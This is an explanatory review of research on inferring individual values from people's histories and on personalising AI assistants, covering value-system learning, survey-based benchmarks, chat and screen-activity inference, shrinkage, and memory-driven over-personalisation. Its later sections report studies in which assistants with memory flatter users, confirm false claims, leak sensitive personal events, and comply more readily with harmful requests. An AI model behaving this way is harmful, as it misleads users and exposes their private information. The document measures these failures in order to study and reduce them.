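Even a carefully considered choice can leave the underlying value unclear. If Ana values independence, she might want an assistant to lay out the arguments when she is choosing a career but to give her a direct answer about a tax form, so that she doesn't have to rely on an accountant. A model that equated independence with a preference for open-ended replies would mispredict what she wants for the tax form.

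Different values can also lead to the same act. Ben might cycle to work to reduce pollution while Clara does it to save money. Their commuting records could be identical, but if their employers offered free parking and petrol, Clara might start driving. To distinguish their values, a model needs examples of choices in which the less polluting option costs more.

The meaning of a value depends on context. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note that fairness can mean a balance of give and take in one setting and an equal division of work in another.

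### What each remedy assumes

One remedy is to model the errors. Search engineers used eye-tracking studies to measure how much a high position in the results attracts clicks, then allowed for this effect when interpreting the clicks. The method assumes that position affects attention in a known way and that the remaining differences in clicks reflect what people find useful.

Impatient choices can make it hard to tell what a person values. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of someone who prefers $5 today to $10 tomorrow but would rather have $10 next Sunday than $5 the day before. A standard model from behavioural economics multiplies the value of all future payments by an extra factor β. With β = 0.4, the $10 tomorrow is worth only $4 now, so the person takes the $5 today. Next week's $10 and $5 are reduced to $4 and $2, so the person prefers the $10. The model fits both choices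 and gives a precise estimate of the person's impatience. But treating β as an error to correct, rather than part of what the person wants, requires a separate assumption.

A system can also compare a person's more automatic behaviour with their less automatic behaviour. If Ana often clicks on angry headlines but rarely finishes the articles, impulse probably explains many of the clicks. But reading to the end also involves some impulse, so the system needs a psychological model to estimate what she would do without any. Kleinberg and Mullainathan wrote in 2023 that they knew of no formal technique that combined psychology and machine learning in this way.

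Another remedy is to combine choices with stated preferences. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they watched in the past month and asking how well it matches their goals. Some support comes from research in which many people reported watching more television than they endorsed afterwards. Since few users will answer such questions regularly, Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose surveying a small sample and learning how behaviour relates to the answers. If 50-year-olds regret eating a lot of Doritos and teenage athletes don't, the pantry could treat the two groups' purchases differently.

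The correction assumes that the answers reflect considered preferences and that the relationship holds for people who did not take part. It is also a problem for a personalised model because it is based on what similar people said, so a 50-year-old who loves Doritos and doesn't regret eating them would get the wrong correction.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take a third approach, called value-system learning. They first fix what each value means in a domain, then infer only how much weight each person gives it. In their example, a driver cares about efficiency, scored as negative travel time, and sustainability, scored as negative fuel use.

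| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability still takes the slower highway because it saves so much fuel. From this choice, an observer can infer only that the weight on efficiency is less than about 2.7 times the weight on sustainability, but might wrongly conclude that sustainability matters more to the driver. Seeing the driver choose among routes with other combinations of time and fuel would narrow the range of possible weights. The weights also depend on the units, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them even if the driver's priorities stayed the same.

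In this method each weight belongs to a named value, whereas in LoRe the weights apply to unnamed base scores. The method learns what the values mean from experts' judgements of which of two options better serves each value. It then fits a person's weights to that person's choices.

Value-system learning depends on demanding assumptions. Someone has to identify all the relevant values beforehand, and everyone has to understand them in roughly the same way. Each person's values must combine into a weighted sum with no negative weights, and people must choose rationally according to that sum. If a driver avoids the highway out of fear, or doesn't know that it exists, the method will wrongly infer that the driver doesn't care about fuel. Value-system learning therefore helps when a value can lead to different acts, but it assumes that impulse, ignorance and error don't affect choices. Holgado-Sánchez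 and colleagues tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about a road network inspired by Shanghai's, where they could choose the agents' values.

### What prediction can do without an answer

Many useful services can work without determining what a person values. A smart pantry can reorder milk whether its owner drinks it for health, taste or habit, and an assistant can learn that a user wants recipes in metric units without knowing why. In such cases, the best action is the same whichever explanation of the person's behaviour is true, and the person can easily correct a wrong prediction.

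The explanations matter when they lead to different actions, as with the angry posts. If impulse could add anything from 0 to 1.2 to the posts' appeal, Ana's record shows only that she values them at somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that even such a range is useful, because it lets a system treat some choices as weaker evidence than others. The system could rely on Ana's clicks on gardening articles but ask her whether she wants the angry posts.

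## How accurately have individual values been inferred from histories?

Many different values could explain the same choices, so researchers check an inferred value against something the person says directly, such as a survey answer, a questionnaire score or their judgment of the inference. The accuracy they find depends on how directly the history reflects the person's values. Predicting someone's view of abortion from their views on religion requires much less inference than working out from their emails why they keep putting off a task.

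An assistant has to infer a person's values from their history, then use those values to give better advice. Most studies test only one of these steps.

### Predicting stated views from other stated views

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built from the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 70 countries about their social, political, economic and religious views. The benchmark turns about 93,000 people's answers to 253 questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model receives up to 200 of one person's statements and predicts which statement the person chose for each of 39 other questions.

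The test covers 800 people. One version counts similar answers, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", as the same, and the other counts them as different.

| Basis of the prediction | Grouped answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer in the survey | 65.0% | 48.7% |
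| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the survey, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

With grouped answers, the 200 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost nine points, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been more accurate. The same was true of all ten untrained models in the test, none newer than 2024. The most common answer has an advantage, as it did in the survey studies that Ahn and colleagues examined, because it comes from other people's responses to the same question. The models did use the personal statements, but they estimated poorly what people usually answer.

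Training largely solved that problem. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to pick a respondent's answer to one question from some of their other statements, using many respondents for each of the 253 questions. Its accuracy on grouped answers rose from 54.3 to 74.7 per cent, almost ten points higher than always choosing the most common answer, so a person's stated views help predict their other views. They also helped more than demographics. A model trained and tested on demographic details alone reached 67.4 per cent, compared with 73.5 for one trained and tested on value statements.

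A much simpler method came within about one percentage point of the best model. It finds the respondents whose statements overlap most with the person's own and predicts their most common answer, much as collaborative filtering does for films. It achieved this only with the full pool of about 92,000 respondents. With 1,600, it scored 70.4 per cent.

The training covered the same questions as the test, so these results are little evidence of how the model would handle a new one. Some of the statements also aren't values in Schwartz's sense. "I feel very secure these days" describes a feeling, and other questions concern corruption or trust. The benchmark therefore tests how well up to 200 of a person's direct answers predict their other direct answers, a link that comes before either of the two an assistant needs.

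### From casual chats to a questionnaire

Users are more likely to talk to an assistant about their day than to give it 200 statements of their views. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested whether such conversations reveal a person's values. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with Day, a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to behave like a good friend, with no mention of values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days, on topics such as work, friends, food and games.

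The participants also completed the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values. A language model then answered the same items on each participant's behalf, using only the chats. On the six-point scale, its answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and was within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. A random guess would match exactly 17 per cent of the time and be within one point a third to half of the time.

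When most people give similar answers, it is easy to infer an answer close to a person's real one. The table therefore includes weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the inferred answers agree with the real ones no better than if they were randomly shuffled.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
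| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Stimulation | 34.9% | 61.9% | 0.37 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Protecting one's public image | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For freedom of thought, the model's answers were within one point in three-quarters of cases, but they were almost no help in telling which participants cared about it more. For humility, its answers were further off on average but distinguished better between people.

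Across all 19 values, kappa averages about 0.25. Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between inferred and self-reported values. Part of that correlation could arise because most people rank the values similarly. With only 20 participants, all these figures are rough.

The model tended to overstate the importance of independence and understate that of tradition and power. It sometimes scored a value low because the subject had never come up, as when it gave national security a 2 for a man who had given it a 5. It rated another participant's interest in wealth at 2 instead of 5, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. It took one woman's remarks about being embarrassed to exist as a sign that she strongly wanted to avoid being shamed by others, although she said she didn't much care what other people thought.

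The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. Some participants realised they had misread an item, and one Korean participant said people from her country tend to choose the middle of the scale. In such cases the model's answer may have been closer to the truth than the participant's own.

### Feeling understood

Each participant also saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire answers and one from the model's, and picked the better representation. Fifteen of the 20 chose the chart from their own answers, compared with about ten expected by chance.

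At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. This is an opinion about AI in general, and they gave it after reading the model's explanations, which were written in the first person and referred to their own chats. The explanations could be very persuasive. When the man who had given national security a 5 read why the model had given it a 2, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

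The participant may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues see his case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The questionnaire answers are better evidence of accuracy than the participants' later impressions, because participants answered before they saw any explanation.

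### The same person in different company

A chatbot's record covers only one of a person's relationships, and people may express different values in others. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared 79 chat logs from 18 people, who each supplied three to seven logs of conversations with friends, relatives, colleagues or groups. The language model Gemma 3 27B rated how strongly the person expressed each of ten Schwartz values in each conversation. It could also answer "no data"; in pilot tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up, the same error as with national security.

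The system averaged the ratings into a value profile for each relationship, giving more weight to the more revealing conversations. It then matched held-out conversations to relationships using only the values expressed in them. It chose the right relationship 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance. The profiles therefore differed between relationships but overlapped a good deal.

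Some of the differences came from the role a person played. One participant, who had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another, expressed more power and less benevolence in the one he led. Other differences came from the group's subject. A group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible talked a lot about achievement.

Before seeing their profiles, participants said whether they showed more of a given value towards one contact than towards another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The questions covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones could well be lower.

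Koo and colleagues don't treat these profiles as estimates of a person's underlying values. One participant said that he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. Another texted his friends but phoned his father about anything substantive, so those conversations left no text to analyse. Similarly, an assistant that someone uses mainly at work may learn the values they express there and apply them to a question about family.

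Even with a complete record, a model has to infer which value a text expresses, and people disagree about this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, collected ratings of 5,211 social media posts from 1,079 people. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All its raters thought it expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Agreement among raters was low across the posts, and agreement between the raters and a standard GPT model was even lower. When Epstein and colleagues adapted a model to each rater using a few of that person's ratings, its predictions matched the rater better than other people's ratings did. Some errors in an inferred profile may therefore come from different ideas of what a value means, and a longer history would not remove them.

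### From behaviour on a computer to motives

People type and click for most of the day without discussing what they care about. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, tried to infer their motives from this activity in three steps:

1. A program takes screenshots as the user types and clicks. A model that can process images transcribes them and describes what the user is doing. These descriptions are the observations.
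2. A language model groups observations from the same day that form a pattern or conflict with one another, and proposes a motive that would explain each group. One observation can support several motives or none.
3. The model then groups the motives from different days in the same way and proposes broader ones. It records the situations in which each applies and the observations behind it.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of Amy, who asks ChatGPT to make her academic paper more theoretical and then rejects the result as too pretentious. She also keeps changing ChatGPT's text to match her own tone. The model infers that her desire to write faster conflicts with her strong personal voice. With evidence from more sessions, it infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication without seeming inaccessible.

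Behaviour is ambiguous, so a model can let one observation support several motives. For example, juggling administrative tasks suggests a habit of taking on too much if the person has also volunteered for extra duties, but it suggests procrastination if more important work is unfinished. The surrounding behaviour narrows the possible explanations, but the inference still depends on assumptions about what usually motivates people.

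To check the inferences, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. Half of the 174 ratings were for statements from the new method, and half were for statements from an earlier system that mostly reports facts, such as which timer someone uses when working.

| Participants' average rating | Inferred motives | Mostly factual statements |
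|---|---|---|
| The statement is accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| It reveals something important about who I am | 1.17 | −0.37 |

Participants found the motives much more revealing but somewhat less accurate. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, though a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss.

Only the participants judged the statements, and their judgments weren't checked against a questionnaire or later behaviour. They know things about themselves that no screenshot shows, so their agreement is some evidence of accuracy. But people readily accept vague descriptions as true of themselves in particular, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. One participant accepted that she existed in a constant state of preparation as a way of putting off intellectually challenging tasks, and many students would probably recognise themselves in that statement. Nobody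 rated statements about another participant, so we can't tell from this study how much of their agreement came from statements fitting them specifically.

Some inferences were wrong because they included a judgement. The system inferred that cooking with friends competed with one man's research and described this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not see that as a problem. Another participant's recording took place during her spring break, so several statements described how she was that week and not how she usually saw herself.

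### Can an assistant use a profile it already has?

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tests whether an assistant can fit its advice to a person's values when those values are already known. The value profiles come from questionnaires, not from histories. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 959 Americans complete the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire and selected 152 very different profiles for the tests.

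The method starts by choosing the values that matter for the question. A language model scores the relevance of each value to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this by the value's importance to the user, measured relative to the user's own average, and keeps the two values with the highest products. Suppose Ana asks whether she should leave a steady job to start a business:

| Value | Importance to Ana | Relevance to the question | Product |
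|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Achievement | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Benevolence | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The assistant would base its advice on self-direction and achievement. Benevolence matters more to Ana than achievement does, but it isn't relevant to this question. The prompt would also include an instruction to give security less weight.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh try three ways of applying the chosen values:

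- The prompt names and defines them and asks for advice in line with them.
- Activation steering also changes the model's internal activations as it writes. For each value, it adds a direction calculated by comparing the activations for texts that express the value with those for texts that don't.
- A small set of extra weights for each value, called an adapter, supplements the prompt. Direct preference optimisation trains it to favour replies that express the value.

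The questions came from 1,501 scenarios, written by a language model, in which two values conflict. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real users in WildChat, a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved such a conflict.

All three methods produced replies that fitted the profiles better than those of an assistant whose prompt contained the user's demographics, the user's entire value profile, or no personal information. Combining the adapters with the prompt worked best. The advantage over the full profile suggests that selecting the relevant values matters. The methods had the most difficulty with values such as power and achievement, which concern a person's own success.

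"Better" here means that the values expressed in a reply matched those in the profile more closely. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a language model to judge which values a text expresses. They object to asking users whether a reply reflects their values, because this would confuse alignment with other things. They cite earlier research in which language model labels matched the consensus of human annotators well, but the low agreement that Epstein and colleagues found is a reason for caution.

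Their stated aim is for replies to reflect the user's priorities, not to predict or match the user's decisions. The study therefore tests whether a known profile can change what an assistant writes, but not whether the advice is any better. If Ana cares little about security, advice that plays it down will match her profile, but she may especially need a reminder of the risk.

There is some evidence that people recognise their own values in a text. In one part of the study by Yun and colleagues, a language model answered questions as if it were the participant, and participants rated how much each answer was like them on a scale of 1 to 6. They did not know what information the model had used to write the answers.

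| What the model used | Question about wealth | Question about community and freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |

Both kinds of personal information worked clearly better than random values. But a random profile can combine priorities that few real people share, so a typical participant's profile would have been a stricter comparison. The ratings also don't separate what an answer said from how it sounded, as Yun and colleagues acknowledge, and only the chats showed the model how a participant writes. The answers were not advice, and a person can recognise their own opinion in a text without finding it useful to hear from an assistant.

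### From a real history to help for the same person

Only Zhao and colleagues infer motives from a person's recorded behaviour, use those motives to propose help, and have the same person judge the proposals. Twelve new participants recorded their screens for at least four days. The system inferred their motives from the first three days and used the last day to identify tasks they were working on. For each task, one version of an AI agent proposed actions using the two most relevant motives, while the other used only facts about the task.

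One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. The system had inferred that she switched to browsing when work was difficult or uncertain. The agent with this information proposed dividing the report into small tasks with planned breaks, while the agent without it proposed drafting an outline.

Participants rated 140 proposals for 35 tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Proposals based on inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

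It is less clear that the proposals were better because the system inferred the motives correctly. Small tasks and planned breaks would help many people struggling with a report, and an agent told to consider why people put off work might have suggested them without any screenshots. The system also chose tasks where it expected personal help to make a difference, which favoured the version with personal information.

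Most of the ratings are of proposals the agent had not yet carried out. It attempted a sample of the proposals from both versions and completed 72 per cent of them, and participants rated the quality of the work between "somewhat poorly" and "neither poorly nor well". The study ended there, so it doesn't show whether, over the following weeks, the help served what participants cared about.

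## When does a model fit a person's past too closely?

Models can fit a person's past too closely in three ways, and each needs a different test.

| Failure | Example | Test that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning noise from a few choices | Ana happens to pick the shorter reply four times out of five, and the assistant becomes terse | Predict choices she made on other occasions and compare the accuracy with a pooled model's |
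| Carrying a real preference into the wrong setting | Ana likes cooking, and the assistant explains web security with recipes | Ask questions unrelated to the preference, with and without her history |
| Satisfying a preference at the cost of accuracy or safety | Ana believes a false health claim, and the assistant confirms it | Check the replies against a standard that does not depend on what she likes |

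If a model predicts Ana's later choices well, that rules out only the first failure. If she prefers replies that agree with her, a model that favours agreement will predict her choices accurately even when she is wrong.

### Reading too much into a few choices

Suppose people on average pick the shorter of two replies half the time, and Ana picks it in four of her first five choices. Her record alone suggests a rate of 80 per cent. But a person with no preference has a 19 per cent chance of picking the shorter reply at least four times out of five, so if an assistant has many users, many of them will have such records by chance.

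Shrinkage corrects for this by moving a person's estimate towards the population's average. In effect, it adds n₀ imaginary choices made at the population's rate:

estimate = (short replies chosen + n₀ × population rate) / (choices made + n₀)

If n₀ is 10, Ana's estimate is (4 + 5) / (5 + 10), or 60 per cent. If she keeps choosing the shorter reply at the same rate, the estimate reaches 75 per cent after 50 choices, because her 50 real choices outweigh the 10 imaginary ones.

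The right n₀ depends on how much people differ. A value of 10 suits a population whose true rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If most people strongly favoured either short or long replies, a value of 1 might be better. Ana's estimate would then be 75 per cent after five choices. Developers can try several values on earlier users and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of the calculation.

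PReF's penalty on large weights and Meta Reward Modeling's common starting weights have a similar effect.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate reward model, without this protection, on each annotator's choices between TL;DR summaries. With 1,000 training samples, these individual models were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a pooled model. An existing reward model trained on other data reached 65 per cent.

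The researchers also tested simulated newcomers who had made between 30 and 300 choices. Training the pooled model further on a newcomer's choices slightly lowered its accuracy, from 74 per cent to between 71 and 73 per cent. Group preference optimisation, which learns from earlier users how to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, reached 83 per cent with only 30 choices. But on another dataset, where users had opposite tastes, its accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent.

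Using other people's data can also make predictions worse for someone with unusual tastes. One of the simulated users agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. Accuracy in predicting this user's choices was 35 per cent for a pooled model, 57 per cent for a shared model with user embeddings, and 71 per cent for a separate model. Yet the shared model beat the separate ones for six of the other seven users, so comparing only average accuracy would have hidden how much worse it did for this user.

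### Bringing up the past in the wrong place

Over-personalisation means using information about a user where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or misleading. This can happen even when the information is correct, so better estimates of a person's preferences won't prevent it.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested how often memory leads assistants into this mistake. They took the histories of 20 people from LoCoMo, a dataset of long conversations, and used language models to write 1,700 questions, which human reviewers then checked. The questions fall into three groups:

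- *Irrelevance.* The question has nothing to do with the user's interests, or only appears to. For example, someone who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and a good answer leaves cooking out.
- *Repetition.* The user asks different questions about one broad interest. The score falls as the replies become more alike.
- *Sycophancy.* The user states something false, refers to an event that is not in the assistant's memory, or seeks support in a moral dispute.

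Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models, both without memory and with each of four memory systems. The simplest system retrieves earlier text that resembles the question. The other three (Mem0, MemU and MemOS) extract and organise information about the user. Adding memory lowered the average score by 26 to 61 per cent. The table gives some of GPT-4o-mini's results, on a scale where 100 is best.

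| Type of question | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the user's interests | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Only seemingly related to them | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| False statement of fact | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Moral dispute | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Event that is not in memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

An assistant without memory cannot mention the user's hobbies, so it gets almost full marks for irrelevance. The fall in score therefore shows the harm that memory can do, but not its benefits. A separate recall test suggests that over-personalisation is not just a side effect of good recall. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 78 out of 100 for recall and Mem0 scored 6, yet their OP-Bench averages were similar, at 42 and 46.

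Part of the problem is retrieval. The memory systems returned many entries even when nothing in memory was related to the question. After adjusting for length, Hu and colleagues found that the language models gave these entries more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is the weight a model assigns to each part of its input as it writes. This finding fits their view that memories crowd out the question, although attention weights alone do not show what caused a reply.

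In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models. They measured how often a memory from one part of life, such as education, inappropriately affected an answer about another, such as health. The median failure rate among 18 models was 53 per cent. They built the test with a program that searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure applies to difficult cases and is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

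### A tax that depends on the model

PersonaMem-v3 describes an "over-personalization tax", in which a model that is better at using personal context may also use it when it shouldn't. Jiang and colleagues measured restraint with three tasks. The model had to answer general questions without adding unneeded personal details, avoid exposing sensitive events such as a divorce or an illness, and leave out preferences when using them would be awkward or the user had asked it not to.

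| Average restraint score | Full history | Written summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 69.9% |

The summary that improved GPT-5.5's personalised answers by 11 points also reduced its restraint by about four. For Gemini, both scores improved, so better personalisation does not always reduce restraint. Gemini revealed private information in 36.6 per cent of its answers to the questions about sensitive events when it had the full history, and in 6.5 per cent when it had a summary.

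One possible explanation is that Gemini's summaries left out the sensitive events. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave each model the summary the other had written. GPT-5.5 showed less restraint with Gemini's summary, while Gemini showed more with GPT-5.5's, so Gemini's own summaries do not seem to have been unusually safe. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper's text reports changes of about 8 and 10 points, while its table reports 4.7 and 1.5.

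Raw records of sensitive events seem to reduce a model's restraint. Adding 40 posts about such events to the summary lowered restraint by 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and by 5.5 points for Gemini, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed it by less than one point. So a developer can't assume that a memory format that makes one model more discreet will do the same for another.

### Remembered beliefs and agreement

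Tuning on people's ratings can encourage flattery, as PRISM-X showed, and putting a user's history in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with real histories from 38 American college students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this history, and had a language model judge whether the replies were too agreeable.

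Adding a memory profile, a condensed description of the student, increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the student's actual conversations raised its agreement by 25 per cent. Neither significantly changed GPT-5.1's agreement.

Some of the increase may have little to do with personal information. Synthetic conversations that did not come from the students raised agreement by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 9 per cent for Gemini. A long conversation of any kind may make some models more agreeable.

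In another part of the study, students rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. Learning more about a person can therefore worsen this mirroring, although it usually reduces the errors from a few noisy choices.

The way a system stores the past also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with a memory system gave more sycophantic answers on its benchmark, MIST, than models given the earlier chats themselves. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories, possibly because it turns a passing remark into a flat statement about the user and drops the doubts and corrections around it.

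Pulipaka and colleagues also tested models on questions that call for a neutral answer, with the user's beliefs stored in memory. The median failure rate was 97 per cent, again on cases found by searching for failures. Models were most sycophantic when a question touched on the user's identity.

### What tuning costs in safety and reasoning

These studies put memories in the prompt, while Dong and colleagues studied reward models trained on individual preferences. They compared eight approaches, including a pooled model, a separate model for each user, variational preference learning, retrieved examples in the prompt, and a shared model with user embeddings trained with the same kind of two-part loss as P-DPO.

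One of the three datasets, TL;DR, contains real choices by its five most active annotators. The other two use simulated users. Personal-LLM has eight, each an existing reward model, and P-SOUPS has six, with opposite preferences about expertise, level of detail and style. The table gives reward-model accuracy with the largest training sets.

| Dataset | Pairs on which any users disagreed | Pooled model | Separate models | Shared model with user embeddings |
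|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |

The best personalised model gained 4 points over the pooled one on TL;DR, 14 on Personal-LLM and 37 on P-SOUPS. Disagreement alone doesn't explain this pattern, because at least 30 per cent of users departed from the majority on 27 per cent of pairs in TL;DR and only 16 per cent in Personal-LLM. The simulated users are perfectly consistent, while real annotators sometimes contradict themselves, and a model can't learn from disagreement that is only noise.

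To look for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on each dataset. They then tested it on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model gives a higher score to the better of two replies.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% |
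| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% |

Dong and colleagues call such losses a "personalization tax", but pooled training caused larger losses in every case, so fitting individuals does not by itself explain them. Further training on a narrow set of preferences may weaken what a model learned before, and the contradictory labels in P-SOUPS may make this worse for a pooled model.

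The paper's headline figure is a decline of up to 20 per cent on safety and reasoning. In this table, individual tuning lowered scores by at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Individual tuning on P-SOUPS did lower a score by 20 points, but that was on ordinary chat. The test also measures a reward model's judgement, so it does not show how much less safe an assistant's own replies would become.

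No one seems to have published a repeat of this tuning test with newer models. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports a related problem with memory. Harmless personal memories made assistants more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories, and the size of the increase depended on how the system stored those memories.

### Choosing which memories to use

One remedy is to remove irrelevant memories before the model answers. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing them. With GPT-4o-mini, the more effective methods raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20 per cent but lowered recall scores by up to 8.5 per cent. Others left recall intact but raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7 per cent. With all five methods, the assistant still scored well below the assistant without memory on OP-Bench.

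Filtering by similarity fails when a memory resembles the question but is irrelevant to it. For the questions that only seemed related to the user's interests, the memories MemU retrieved had an average similarity of around 80 per cent, so a similarity filter would probably have kept them.

A simpler remedy is to group the memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. Across seven models on PersistBench, the best version reduced leakage between areas by 8.8 per cent on average and kept the memories useful. The method required no change to the models or to the memories themselves.

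Developers can also train a reward model to recognise when people want an assistant to use its memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, the same model wrote one reply with nine of the person's memories and one without any. The instructions for using the memories varied.

| Instruction | Preferred the reply with memories | Preferred the reply without | No preference |
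|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked the replies less as the push to personalise grew stronger. The researchers chose questions for which memory substantially changed the reply, so these shares may not hold for ordinary questions. Still, the participants judged how their own information was used, which the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study could not do.

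The new reward model scores each pair of replies on 12 features, such as length, the relevance of the memories and unwarranted assumptions about the user. It learns the weight of each feature from people's choices. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, it predicted the choice correctly 72.8 per cent of the time, while always picking the reply without memory would have been right 55.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's direct judgements were correct 58.1 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 also favoured the reply with memories in about 67 per cent of pairs, while participants favoured it in 45 per cent, so an assistant trained on such judgements would probably personalise too much.

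Much of the improvement came from features unrelated to memory. Without the three memory features, the reward model still reached 67.0 per cent, and the two largest weights were for headings and length. Because the weights are the same for everyone, the model has learned when people in general like an assistant to use its memory, which may differ from what Ana likes. Nobody has yet used the model to train an assistant.

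### Testing new contexts and setting limits

The test participants in that study were absent from the training data, which shows that the weights carry over to new people, but not that they carry over to new situations. To test that, a developer would hold out a whole context, such as every question about health, and train on the rest. A random split would put some health questions in both sets, so a model could do well by learning habits that apply only to health.

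The difference can be large. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of SocSci210, the fine-tuned model lost most of its ability to predict individuals in new experiments. Leaving out whole contexts shows the developer which preferences are safe to generalise, although it doesn't improve the model by itself.

Shrinkage can then work within one person's history. Suppose we estimate that Ana chooses short replies 60 per cent of the time overall, but she picks the short reply in only one of five questions about her health. If her overall rate counts as ten choices, the estimate for health is (1 + 6) / 15, or 47 per cent. The assistant would stop favouring short replies to health questions without changing its style elsewhere. The right weight for the overall rate depends on how much people's preferences vary between contexts, and tests on left-out contexts can help to estimate that variation.

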